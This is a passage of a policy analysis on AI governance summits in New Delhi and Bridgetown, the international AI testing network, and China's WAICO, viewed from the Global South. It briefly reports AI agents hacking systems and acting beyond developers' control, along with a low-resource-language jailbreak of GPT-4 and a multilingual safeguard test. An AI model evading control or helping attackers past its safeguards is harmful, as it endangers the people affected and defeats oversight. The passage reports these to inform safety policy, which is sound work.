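The leading powers also believe they would lose less by refusing such a treaty than by accepting it. In 1996 a group of retired American generals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly told their president that the army could manage without anti-personnel mines. Donald Trump, by contrast, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", ITWeb reports. Campaigners against landmines could also introduce a minister to people who had lost their legs, but there are no victims to meet from a catastrophe that has not happened, and after one it may be too late for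 a treaty.

Negotiations on frontier AI would face almost the same procedural problem. If governments negotiate by consensus, a state that wants no limits can stall, and the others will have to make concessions to keep it in the talks. Southern governments could insist on voting rules before they discuss substance, but they would then risk losing the countries whose companies build the models. Those absences would weaken an AI agreement more than similar absences weakened the landmine treaty.

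Global South countries can also use the methods of the Costa Rica conference in negotiations on catastrophic AI risk. Dozens of countries with small foreign ministries agreed on a common demand, found European partners and kept autonomous weapons on the agenda for years. Their bargaining power came from their votes, their moral standing and the option of leaving the talks. They obtained a draft and a deadline, but no military power has yet given up an autonomous weapon as a result.

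The ICRC has begun to connect the two subjects. ABC Color reported that after the November conference the ICRC argued that rules on autonomous weapons had become more urgent because AI systems were proving able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. But governments have left a gap in how they divide the work. The UN's scientific panel may not study military uses of AI, and the Geneva draft no longer mentions design and development. If an army adapts a frontier model to choose targets, the draft covers how soldiers use it, but neither the panel nor the Geneva talks have a clear mandate to ask how the developer trained the model or whether anyone can predict what it will do.

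## Summits hosted by India and Barbados

A summit host can decide by itself what the meeting is about, while the UN's scientific panel and the Geneva talks work within mandates that many governments had to agree on. India held a large AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and Barbados and the United Nations held a smaller one in Bridgetown that November.

### What a host controls

The host of a summit chooses its title, themes and guests, and decides who speaks in the main hall and who gets a side room. It also writes the first draft of any declaration, which is probably its most useful power, since other delegations mostly respond by asking for changes. If the draft leaves out loss of control over AI, another delegation has to push to add it, and few diplomats will spend much effort on a non-binding text.

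However, the host cannot make anyone sign. A global AI summit without the United States or China looks like a failure, so either of them can make deletions a condition of taking part. The host also has little control over what happens afterwards. A company can drop a promise it made at the summit, and the next host can choose a different focus.

The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with a declaration on severe risks from frontier AI. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to set shared thresholds for severe risk, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Sixteen companies also promised not to deploy a system if they could not keep its risks within limits, according to eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*. The Paris summit of February 2025, which France chaired with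 India, shifted its focus to investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, according to UN Geneva (2025).

Governments from the Global South had already signed a declaration that addressed catastrophic risk from AI at Bletchley, the first summit in the series. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* lists 28 countries that signed, and 11 of them are in the Global South, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

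### The New Delhi declaration

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to take place in a developing country. Its official themes were people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. The other six covered skills, social inclusion, efficiency and resilience, science, shared access to AI resources, and economic growth.

António Guterres said that meeting in India had brought the discussion closer to the realities of much of the world, and that the future of AI could not be left to "a handful of countries" or "the whims of a few billionaires", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. He also asked for clean power for data centres, investment in workers and protection for children, UN India reports.

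In the end 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration, about three times as many countries as at Bletchley. They included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris. The declaration covers the same subjects as the working groups and supports several voluntary projects, including a charter on spreading access to AI resources and a shared collection of AI applications that have worked in one country and could be copied in others.

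Catastrophic risk received much less space in New Delhi than it had at Bletchley in 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration* (UK government, 2023), governments recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", gave their developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to explain how they would prevent misuse and "issues of control". The equivalent passage from New Delhi is a few sentences on secure and trustworthy AI, which support voluntary measures led by industry. It does not mention catastrophe or loss of control, or take up the thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul.

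At the summit, a group of leading foreign and Indian developers voluntarily committed to publishing anonymous data on how people use their models, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also committed to testing their models in more languages and local settings.

Testing in more languages matters for preventing misuse as well as for development. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. When they could try several such languages, they got around GPT-4's safeguards with 79% of the requests. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English could miss a way of getting dangerous instructions from its model. Still, the companies did not promise to withhold a model that failed the multilingual tests.

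Speakers in New Delhi did discuss catastrophic risk. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Josephine Teo of Singapore and Gobind Singh Deo of Malaysia, both ministers for digital affairs, spoke at a session on international safety coordination alongside Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long funded work on catastrophic risk. Sam Altman told the main summit that AI might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The declaration does not propose such a body.

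### India's reasons and the safety researchers' criticism

Three months earlier, in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, India's government had said that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before cautionary restraint, and that India did not yet need a separate AI law. It was already renting out about 38,000 AI chips to Indian start-ups and researchers at a subsidised price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour.

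Indian officials see exclusion as a danger too. If AI works poorly in Tamil or Marathi and only large foreign companies can afford to train it, hundreds of millions of people will depend on others' decisions. Narendra Modi told the summit that AI should be democratised so that people would not become mere raw material for it. On this view, a meeting about access addresses the main risk AI poses to most of the world, a risk that governments had neglected at the earlier summits.

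India also wanted investment. During the summit week, Reliance announced about $110 billion of spending on AI and data centres over seven years, and Adani, another Indian conglomerate, announced $100 billion by 2035. OpenAI agreed to become a customer of the Tata group's new data-centre business. A government that hopes to attract such projects has little reason to make catastrophic risk a prominent topic at its summit.

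Safety researchers objected that the summits had begun for a different purpose. Very few meetings bring ministers together with the heads of the companies that build frontier models, and governments can discuss farming apps and digital skills at many others. A year without progress on severe risks is also a serious setback when models improve so quickly. Governments already had evidence, because Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts had published the second International AI Safety Report, a review that governments commissioned at Bletchley, two weeks before the summit opened.

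Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned for years about losing control of AI, thought the voluntary commitments had some significance and wanted countries to build binding law on them. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw them as another set of generic promises that suited the companies.

Both sides are right that meetings between ministers and the heads of AI companies are scarce. The two groups seldom meet to discuss severe risk, and ministers from poorer countries seldom get to discuss access with them either. India had one meeting and focused it on access, the issue most of its citizens would notice.

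### Whether New Delhi confirms the prediction about growth

In 2023 Abungu and colleagues feared that developing countries would see highly capable AI as essential for growth and would then support weaker international rules. The New Delhi summit seems to confirm this fear. India, the largest developing country with an AI industry, chose the themes, and the summit's text supports growth in detail and safety in general terms.

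This confirmation is weaker than it looks, though, because the change of subject began at the Paris summit, which a rich country hosted. France has its own AI company, Mistral, and wanted investment as much as India did a year later. The wish to build an AI industry explains the change at both summits at least as well as poverty does.

Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the US government totally rejected global governance of AI. India wanted the United States to sign, which France had failed to achieve, and it is hard to imagine the United States signing a text with thresholds or outside inspection. There is no sign that India wrote a draft that was strong on frontier risk, but if it had, the final text might well have been the same.

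The actions of the 11 Southern countries at Bletchley also conflict with the prediction, since they signed a declaration on catastrophic harm when Britain drafted one. India later sought signatures for a declaration about access. Signing either text required very little of the signatories, so the summits show that governments will mostly accept the host's subject, but they don't show what governments would give up for safety or for growth if they had to choose.

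India itself fits the prediction well. It had every opportunity to keep frontier risk near the centre and did not take it.

### Who came to Bridgetown, and why

By the time Barbados held its summit, AI systems had begun to cause the kind of incident safety researchers had warned about. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported other hacking incidents, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

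In an interview with Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said these incidents were the reason for the meeting. He also pointed to the number of leaders who had mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September, which he put at 135, compared with almost 50 the year before. The Assembly president's count for September was slightly lower.

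Barbados has about 280,000 people and no frontier AI industry, but it has an unusual reputation in diplomacy. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, launched the Bridgetown Initiative in 2022 to make international lending fairer to countries exposed to climate disasters. The day before the summit, Guterres told reporters that Barbados was "punching above its weight" on issue after issue, according to allAfrica. Gill gave another reason for the choice, saying that a meeting in Barbados would broaden a safety debate that often includes only the countries with the most advanced systems.

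Accounts of the summit's size differ. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* says the organisers expected about 150 people, while Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* gives more than 250, based on advance information from the UN. Some took part online, which may explain the gap. The organisers expected a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts, AI executives, heads of safety institutes and ministers from Norway and Finland, whose leaders had called in September for control of frontier AI. The UN's scientific panel held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

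Participants met in two roundtables. One dealt with managing AI risk, including testing models and learning from incidents. The other was about access, inclusion and languages. There, the Emirati minister Noura Al Kaabi talked about cultural heritage and her country's Arabic models. Military AI was not on the agenda.

### What Mottley asked of AI companies

Mottley argued that small states rarely get to influence the rules that affect them. In a public conversation with Guterres, she agreed that a Barbadian bank should get compensation from an AI company whose agent had broken into its systems. She also agreed that her government needed a "kill switch", a means of ending its own access to the company's models in an emergency. She said that a buyer must be able to stop what it has bought and that this "has to be a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports.

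These demands on developers are more specific than those most Southern leaders had made at the UN, but they are hard for Barbados to enforce. If an agent running in Virginia emptied accounts at a bank in Bridgetown, the bank could sue in Barbados, but it might need an American court to recognise the judgment before it could collect the money. It would also have to show which agent did the damage and who was responsible, and much of the evidence would have to come from the developer's own records.

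A kill switch would protect Barbados from only some dangers. If the government used a foreign model to run its tax system and the model began deleting records, cutting off access would stop the damage. But this would not stop an agent that attacked from abroad, because the agent would not need Barbados's permission to operate. A switch that stopped the model everywhere would help in that case, but no company is likely to give one to every customer.

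Barbados would also have little bargaining power alone, because its market is small. The demand would be harder to refuse if the other Caribbean states, and then larger buyers such as Brazil or India, put the same clause in their contracts.

Barbados has had some success with this kind of method. When it restructured its debts in 2018 and 2019, it added a clause that let it postpone payments after a major natural disaster. Grenada had negotiated a similar clause a few years earlier. Mottley then campaigned for other lenders to offer the same terms, and in 2023 the World Bank said it would let small vulnerable countries pause repayments after a disaster. The clause cost lenders little because the borrower still paid in the end. A right to switch off one's own access might also cost AI companies little, but they would resist liability for whatever an agent does much harder because it could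 be very expensive.

### What the Bridgetown call contains

The summit issued a Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It calls for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries that cannot afford their own a shared, basic supply of computing power.

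Berliner Zeitung describes the document as a political appeal by the hosts, without firm funding. Guterres wants a global fund for capacity building to start with about $3 billion, but the document names no donors. The ozone fund began in 1990 with less than a tenth of that amount, not adjusted for inflation, but a group of governments had agreed to pay into it, and the proposed fund has no such group.

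The money is needed. According to HeadTopics, Gill cited figures from the *World Development Report 2026* that count 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. If a frontier model helped criminals attack hospitals everywhere at once, many poor countries would have nobody whose job was to respond.

In a brief released on the eve of the summit, the scientific panel also encouraged countries to test models in their own languages, because many models perform worse and can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Such testing lets countries without frontier AI contribute to everyone's safety. Speakers of these languages may find failures that an American laboratory would miss, although the developer decides whether to fix them.

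### What the proposed framework would do

The most important request in the Bridgetown call is for governments to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. The idea came more from the UN than from Barbados. Guterres had asked in July for common approaches to testing and risk management (UN News, 2026), and he proposed the framework to the General Assembly in September.

Its contents are still an outline. The table lists what Guterres and Gill have said about it and the questions negotiators would have to answer.

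| Part of the framework | Purpose | What governments would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shared view of risks | Common terms and a common sense of which dangers come first | Whether loss of control is on the list |
| Comparable testing | Results that a regulator in one country can use in another | Which models to test, and who runs the tests |
| Incident reports | Lessons from serious incidents and near misses | Whether companies must report, and to whom |
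| Independent evaluation | A check on advanced models by people outside the company | How evaluators get access to the models |
| National capacity | Staff and equipment for local testing | Who pays |
| Remaining risks | Insurance and plans for coping with failures | Who bears the cost of a cross-border disaster |

Under the framework, countries would make different choices but use compatible methods. Gill told Goldberg that it would not be uniform global regulation, and HeadTopics reports that he does not consider it a treaty either. The nearest existing model is the risk management framework published in 2023 by NIST, the American standards agency, which gives companies voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and reducing the risks of an AI system.

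A voluntary framework can gain some force if governments use it in their laws or purchasing rules. Colorado's AI law of 2024 gave companies a possible legal defence if they followed NIST's framework. Mottley's government could do something similar by buying only from developers that had passed tests under a UN framework, and a hundred governments with the same rule would together be a large customer.

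Guterres wants the framework to have "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. But unless the framework creates legal duties, that oversight will still depend on the developer's consent or on national law.

Gill also said that the risks from a few American and Chinese laboratories matter, but that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or knowledge of local conditions. He is right, and this wider definition of risk gives more countries a reason to join. But it also makes it easy for negotiators to agree on testing hospital software and put off discussing frontier models, where American objections would be strongest.

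### What has to happen before talks begin

The call does not oblige any government to act. To open formal talks, a state or group of states would have to propose a General Assembly resolution that sets out who takes part, who chairs, how participants reach decisions and what the talks should produce. Barbados could sponsor such a resolution itself. The Assembly could pass it without American support, just as it appointed the scientific panel without American support.

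Governments could also start informally at one of three 2027 meetings that Gill mentioned: the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, a Swiss AI summit in June, or a summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Manchester in December. The Dialogue is the most natural place to start because its co-chairs already have to consult governments on priorities for AI governance. The co-chairs could include the framework among those priorities, but governments would still have to agree on a text.

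The timetable is very short. Guterres asked governments to develop the framework within a year, which means by November 2027. They needed eleven months to work out the details of a panel and a dialogue they had already agreed to create. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may have other priorities. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports his suggestion that countries could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Those are a more realistic first year's work than everything in the table.

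### Reactions from the leading powers and the companies

Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing after the summit, and it was not clear which governments would formally support the call. Trump had said in Shenzhen days earlier that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. China has been more supportive of UN work on AI and voted for the scientific panel, so it may join talks on a framework. Doing so would not commit it to letting outsiders examine Chinese models.

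Companies have been more supportive of managing AI risk in general than of specific measures. At the UN in September, Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and Dario Amodei called badly managed AI a possible risk to humanity as a whole, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, admitted that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". He also said that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Many Southern governments would agree, and faster adoption would also increase Microsoft's sales of cloud services. Smith did not endorse Mottley's conditions in the remarks that allAfrica reports.

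### Interests, incidents and the form of the meeting

The two hosts had different interests because India wants to build AI, while Barbados can only buy it. A country that expects to earn money from an industry has reasons to keep rules light, but one that can only be a customer wants warranties, compensation and a way to switch the product off.

But the incidents had changed what other people talked about too. Guterres devoted most of his New Delhi speech to access, workers and energy. Nine months later, with the same job and the same interests, he was asking for independent oversight of advanced models. France had steered the 2025 summit towards investment, but by November 2026 Emmanuel Macron was promoting a Paris Call for AI Security, even though France still had an AI industry to protect. These changes suggest that India would have found it much harder to leave out loss of control if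 it had hosted its summit in November.

The incidents did not make access less important to Southern governments. Access had its own roundtable in Bridgetown, and the call includes requests for investment and shared chips. Finland's ministry, which might have been expected to stress frontier risk, said the summit's main message was that AI should be developed responsibly and its benefits shared more evenly, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The day after the summit, India voted for the Russian draft on AI, which emphasized access. One vote is little evidence of India's view of catastrophic risk, but it gives no sign that the incidents had changed India's priorities.

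The two meetings also differed in form. India needed dozens of governments, including the United States, to endorse its declaration, so it had to leave out anything they would refuse. Barbados and the UN planned no negotiated outcome and could issue a stronger text in their own names. As a result, both leading powers signed India's declaration, which requires almost nothing of them, but neither has accepted the call for independent oversight that came out of the Barbados meeting.

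India's bargaining power came from the huge market it could offer companies and the friendly venue it could offer the United States. In return it got mostly investment, some of it from firms that would have come anyway, and a promise of better testing in more languages. Barbados had its reputation and the UN's help, but its call is too recent to have changed anyone's conduct. The Swiss summit in June will be a better test of the incidents' effect, because India and the United States will again have to decide what they are willing to sign.

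## Joining bodies led by larger powers: the testing network and China's cooperation organisation

Few Southern governments can expect to host a summit, but most can join a permanent body that a larger power has set up. Kenya has joined two, which have very different terms of membership. One is a network of government institutes that test AI models, which the United States founded with nine partners in November 2024. The other is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement China and 28 other states signed in Shanghai in July 2026.

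| | Testing network | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Ten members, unchanged since 2024 | Any state that the Council approves |
| What members receive | Shared methods and a part in joint tests | Training, joint projects and introductions to suppliers |
| Who sets the agenda | The members' institutes, with Britain coordinating | A Council with one vote per state and a secretariat in Shanghai |
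| Catastrophic risk | Some tests of dangerous skills, such as hacking | A general aim of safe AI |

### Kenya and Singapore in the testing network

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff test advanced models. To find out whether a model could help a hacker, for example, they might give it a mock company network and see how far it can break in. They also try to persuade the model to comply with requests it refuses. They then report their findings to the developer and their own government. The American and British institutes have tested some models before release under voluntary agreements, so they can warn a developer but cannot block a release.

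*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the testing network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Nine of them had already promised in Seoul in May 2024 that their institutes would cooperate. Kenya had not, and the founders probably included it because they wanted an African member.

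The testing network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a 2025 meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes it as a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable testing. The American institute had dropped "safety" from its own name earlier that year, so the new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay.

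Since then the members have mostly written guidance. They published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. In 2026 they finished their first best-practice document at a meeting in Seoul. It is meant for evaluators outside the AI companies and covers choosing what to test, making results comparable and measuring the full extent of a model's abilities, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

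Three members of the testing network published discussion papers alongside the guidance. Singapore's dealt with testing a whole product instead of the model alone, Canada's with how much evaluators should disclose, and France's with what to do first when time and money are short. According to AISI, the French paper advises evaluators to ask what decision a test will inform and to start with light tests. A small regulator could use all three papers, and an evaluator in Nairobi would need the French advice more than one in London.

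### What a test in ten languages found

In the network's first joint test, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on an open-weight model from Meta to see whether they would get the same results. The tests covered academic knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages, which concern how well a model works more than whether it is safe.

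Singapore's institute led a second test, in which Kenya took part. The results came out in 2025. The testers chose two open-weight models, one from Google and one from the French company Mistral. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They used the prompts to try to get the models to help with violent crime, non-violent crime, and breaches of privacy or intellectual property. Some prompts included tricks designed to defeat the safeguards. Another AI model and people who knew the language both graded the answers.

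The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, as they had in the Brown University tests of GPT-4, and the pattern depended on the kind of harm. The automated grader was also less reliable in some languages. This matters because developers rely on automated grading, since nobody can read millions of answers. If the grader marks a harmful answer in Kiswahili as a refusal, the developer will believe its safeguards work.

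The testers also concluded that translations have to fit the culture as well as the words. A prompt about a common American fraud may mean little in Nairobi, where a fraudster would more likely target someone's mobile money account. So a model could pass a translated test and still help with the local version of the crime. Kenya and Singapore contributed local knowledge that the larger members could not easily have produced alone.

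The test had limited potential to influence developers. Both models were already public, so the findings could not delay their release, and neither was a frontier model. Neither Google nor Mistral is known to have changed a model because of the results. Most of the harms the test covered were serious for their victims but far from catastrophic.

A third exercise in 2025 dealt with risks closer to catastrophic ones. Members, again including Kenya, tested AI agents on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. They mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and treated the scores as secondary.

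Kenya and Singapore can bargain in the network with their expertise and languages, which the other members want but could hire. In return they get methods, on-the-job training and some say over what the joint tests cover. Singapore has used this well by leading tests, but it is also rich, and its institute can pay for specialists most African governments could not afford. The network has not given either country a right to examine an unreleased frontier model.

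### India's institute outside the network

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, two months after the network was founded. The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central office coordinates research at universities and other partners. The government's wider AI programme has funded work on deepfakes, biased outputs and privacy, along with tools for finding security weaknesses in models. The institute advises and tests, but has no power to block a model's release.

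India is not among the network's ten members. It could lose something by its absence. More than 80 million people in India speak Telugu as a first language, but the testers chose it for the ten-language test without an Indian institute taking part. The other members lose too, because India has 22 officially recognised languages and a large supply of engineers, and no other Southern country could add as much to the testing of safeguards.

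The network makes no rules, so membership would not bind India. But India prefers to lead where it can, and the network's first members have already chosen its methods. India's absence may also have a practical explanation, such as an institute that is still hiring staff.

### Expert seats at the Safety Report and in Singapore

Southern governments can also nominate people instead of joining as states. The International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that began at Bletchley, has an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Brazil nominated André de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo, and Chile nominated the academic Raquel Pezoa, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Twelve of the 30 countries are in the Global South, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines.

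The nominees advise the chair, Yoshua Bengio, on what the report should contain, and are supposed to promote its findings at home. They don't vote on the text, and the writers decide what the final version says. This protects the science from government interference, but it makes the nominees' influence hard to trace. The January 2025 edition treats the concentration of AI research in a few countries as a separate risk, which is a Southern concern. Outsiders can't tell whether a Southern adviser asked for this or the writers would have included it anyway.

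The second task may matter more. A finance ministry in Santiago is more likely to listen to a Chilean professor who has read the drafts than to a report from London. These advisers also have governments that chose them and may expect them to report back, whereas members of the UN's scientific panel serve in a personal capacity.

In April 2025 Singapore went further and itself convened more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including some from leading American companies and Chinese universities. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which sorts open problems into three groups: measuring a system's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and keeping control of them after release.

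The document argues that rivals can share some safety research without giving away an advantage. For example, two competing companies would both benefit from a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. The document gave American and Chinese researchers a common list of such research problems when their governments were hardly discussing the subject. It provided no funding and did not oblige any company or state to do the research.

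Singapore had little to offer except a place where both sides were willing to meet. Such a place is valuable, but only a few countries can provide one, and Singapore would become less useful as a host if it had to side with one of the powers.

### The agreement signed in Shanghai

China's organisation is a treaty body, with members, votes and a budget. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed the agreement on 16 July 2026 with António Guterres watching. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the resulting 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan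 and South Africa. By 12 August, China's foreign minister put the membership at 38.

The Greek international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) analysed the agreement article by article. Any state may apply, whatever its political system. The organisation is to make AI available to all, close the gap between countries and "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts". Like the UN's scientific panel, it deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching members that need technology with those that can supply it, building skills, and aligning national rules and technical standards.

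The functions that Magliveras lists do not include testing models, reporting incidents or limiting what a developer may build. The aim of safe AI is broad enough to cover loss of control, but nothing yet suggests that the members want to work on it.

The voting rules are better for small states than those of most bodies that a great power has founded. Each member has one vote on the Council, which tries for consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26 of them and 18 votes could carry a decision. (Magliveras puts the minimum for 29 members at 13 votes, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 is 14.)

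China therefore has no veto. On SESEC's list, 29 of the 37 members, more than two-thirds, belong to the Group of 77. If they agreed, they could order a study of loss of control even if China and Russia both objected. In the Geneva weapons talks, an objection from either country would have stopped them.

Equal votes do not give members an equal part in preparing decisions, as Anna Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on the BRICS group, points out in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article for the newspaper Kommersant. The secretariat will be in Shanghai. The members must consider regional balance when they choose its staff and the Council's chair, but the agreement sets no rotation. It also does not provide for a permanent, independent scientific body, so a Council deciding on a technical standard would depend on whoever wrote the paper it was considering. In most cases, the writer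 is likely to have Chinese training or Chinese data.

Money could have a similar effect. Members' contributions are based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which charges the poorest countries least. The Council may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if this does not distort the organisation's work. But Sytnik finds no limit on one donor's share, no compulsory public register of gifts and no separate procedure for conflicts of interest.

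The first states to ratify will have unusual influence, because the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. With three members, two would make a quorum, and a single vote could decide a matter if the other member present abstained. These first members could adopt the rules of procedure, the financial rules and the scale of contributions before most signatories ratify. A Southern government that wants safety on the agenda therefore has a reason to ratify quickly.

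China approved the agreement first, in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government adopted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement itself enters into force that same day, but the site may be confusing the agreement with the decree, since it names no third country that has ratified.

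The members have nevertheless begun to meet. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iranian delegates proposed a department for AI ethics at the organisation's first summit, in Beijing. An Iranian official said some other members liked the idea. Iran also asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models. Its delegate then condemned the military use of AI, which the organisation has no mandate to discuss.

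### What China offers, and what it may want in return

Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 a year, or about seven for each member of the Group of 77 if China spread them evenly. That many could make a real difference to a regulator in Lesotho but almost none to one in Brazil. China also promised to work with regional groups to set up centres for applying AI, and to give 30 countries the MAZU weather-warning system.

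Many of these governments want computing power above all, and China has made no comparable promise to provide it. China would struggle to keep such a promise because its companies produce far fewer AI chips than they need. It can share open-weight models, but even that has become less certain. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* reports that Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to some advanced models.

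Supporters argue that the organisation gives a voice to countries that other bodies leave out. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a security research centre in Beijing, expects it to strengthen the representation of the Global South. Guterres endorsed it on the UN's behalf at the opening of the conference, saying that every nation needed a seat at the table (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). The supporters have a point, since most WAICO members have never been invited to a meeting of the testing network.

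Critics expect China to use the organisation to gather support. The Carnegie Endowment predicted before the signing that Beijing would build a preliminary consensus there and use it to coordinate positions at the UN. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. It would most likely do this through standards. If Chinese engineers train a ministry's staff and a Chinese company supplies its first AI system, the ministry will probably write rules that fit that system. Sytnik notes that China already puts its national standards into contracts and aid programmes around the world, and SESEC sees a resemblance to the Belt and Road Initiative.

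Both views can be right, because a country can receive useful training and also become more inclined to vote with the country that paid for it. Early evidence on the votes is mixed. Zambia signed the agreement in July but abstained in November on the Russian-drafted AI resolution that China supported. Egypt and India, which had not joined, voted for it. One vote can't settle the question, but it suggests that the signatories do not vote with China as a bloc.

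India's absence also weakens the organisation's claim to represent the Global South. Sytnik counts seven of the eleven BRICS members among the signatories, but not India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. She thinks India might join if the organisation proves that its members influence decisions.

For catastrophic risk, the dispute over Beijing's motives may matter less than what the members ask for. China is one of the two countries whose developers most need oversight, and it has created a forum where it can be outvoted. So far the members have asked for access. Southern members could also ask Chinese companies to report serious incidents to the Council, or to let members' experts test a model before release. China could refuse, but these are the countries whose support it set out to win.

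### Kazakhstan and the price of belonging to both

Rivalry between the United States and China ought to help countries whose cooperation both want, because those countries can let the two bid against each other. The strategy has a long history. In 1956, after Egypt had bought weapons from the Soviet bloc, the United States and Britain withdrew their offer to help pay for the Aswan dam. The Soviet Union financed it instead.

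Kazakhstan is trying the strategy with AI. It isn't a member of the Group of 77, but like several Southern states, it has minerals and wants technology. On 25 June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition of around two dozen countries that aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI systems and critical minerals. Three weeks later it signed the agreement in Shanghai. Assel Bitabar explains in RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

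The benefits to the country are mostly still expected. Its government said that Pax Silica could bring investment, technology transfer, AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. China gave it a founding member's seat and gave its president a prominent place at the Shanghai conference. There is no public sign that either power improved its offer in response to the other's.

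In response, the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI cooperation in June, warning that they could not combine Pax Silica with rival initiatives. The draft read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Reuters obtained the draft but could not establish when it would be sent, Outlook Business reports. Beijing has taken the opposite position, at least in public. Its ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

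If the United States sends the letter and intends to act on it, the effect on a country will depend on what that country supplies. Kazakhstan has minerals that American officials want, so it may be able to defy them. Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica and is still considering China's invitation, has more to lose because its data centres need American chips. A state with no minerals and few data centres can join China's organisation freely, but mostly because no larger power is competing for its support.

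An American demand for exclusivity could also divide the South. Governments that have had to choose a supplier will find it harder to support a common position on AI, and each power could reward its partners for staying away from the other's meetings.

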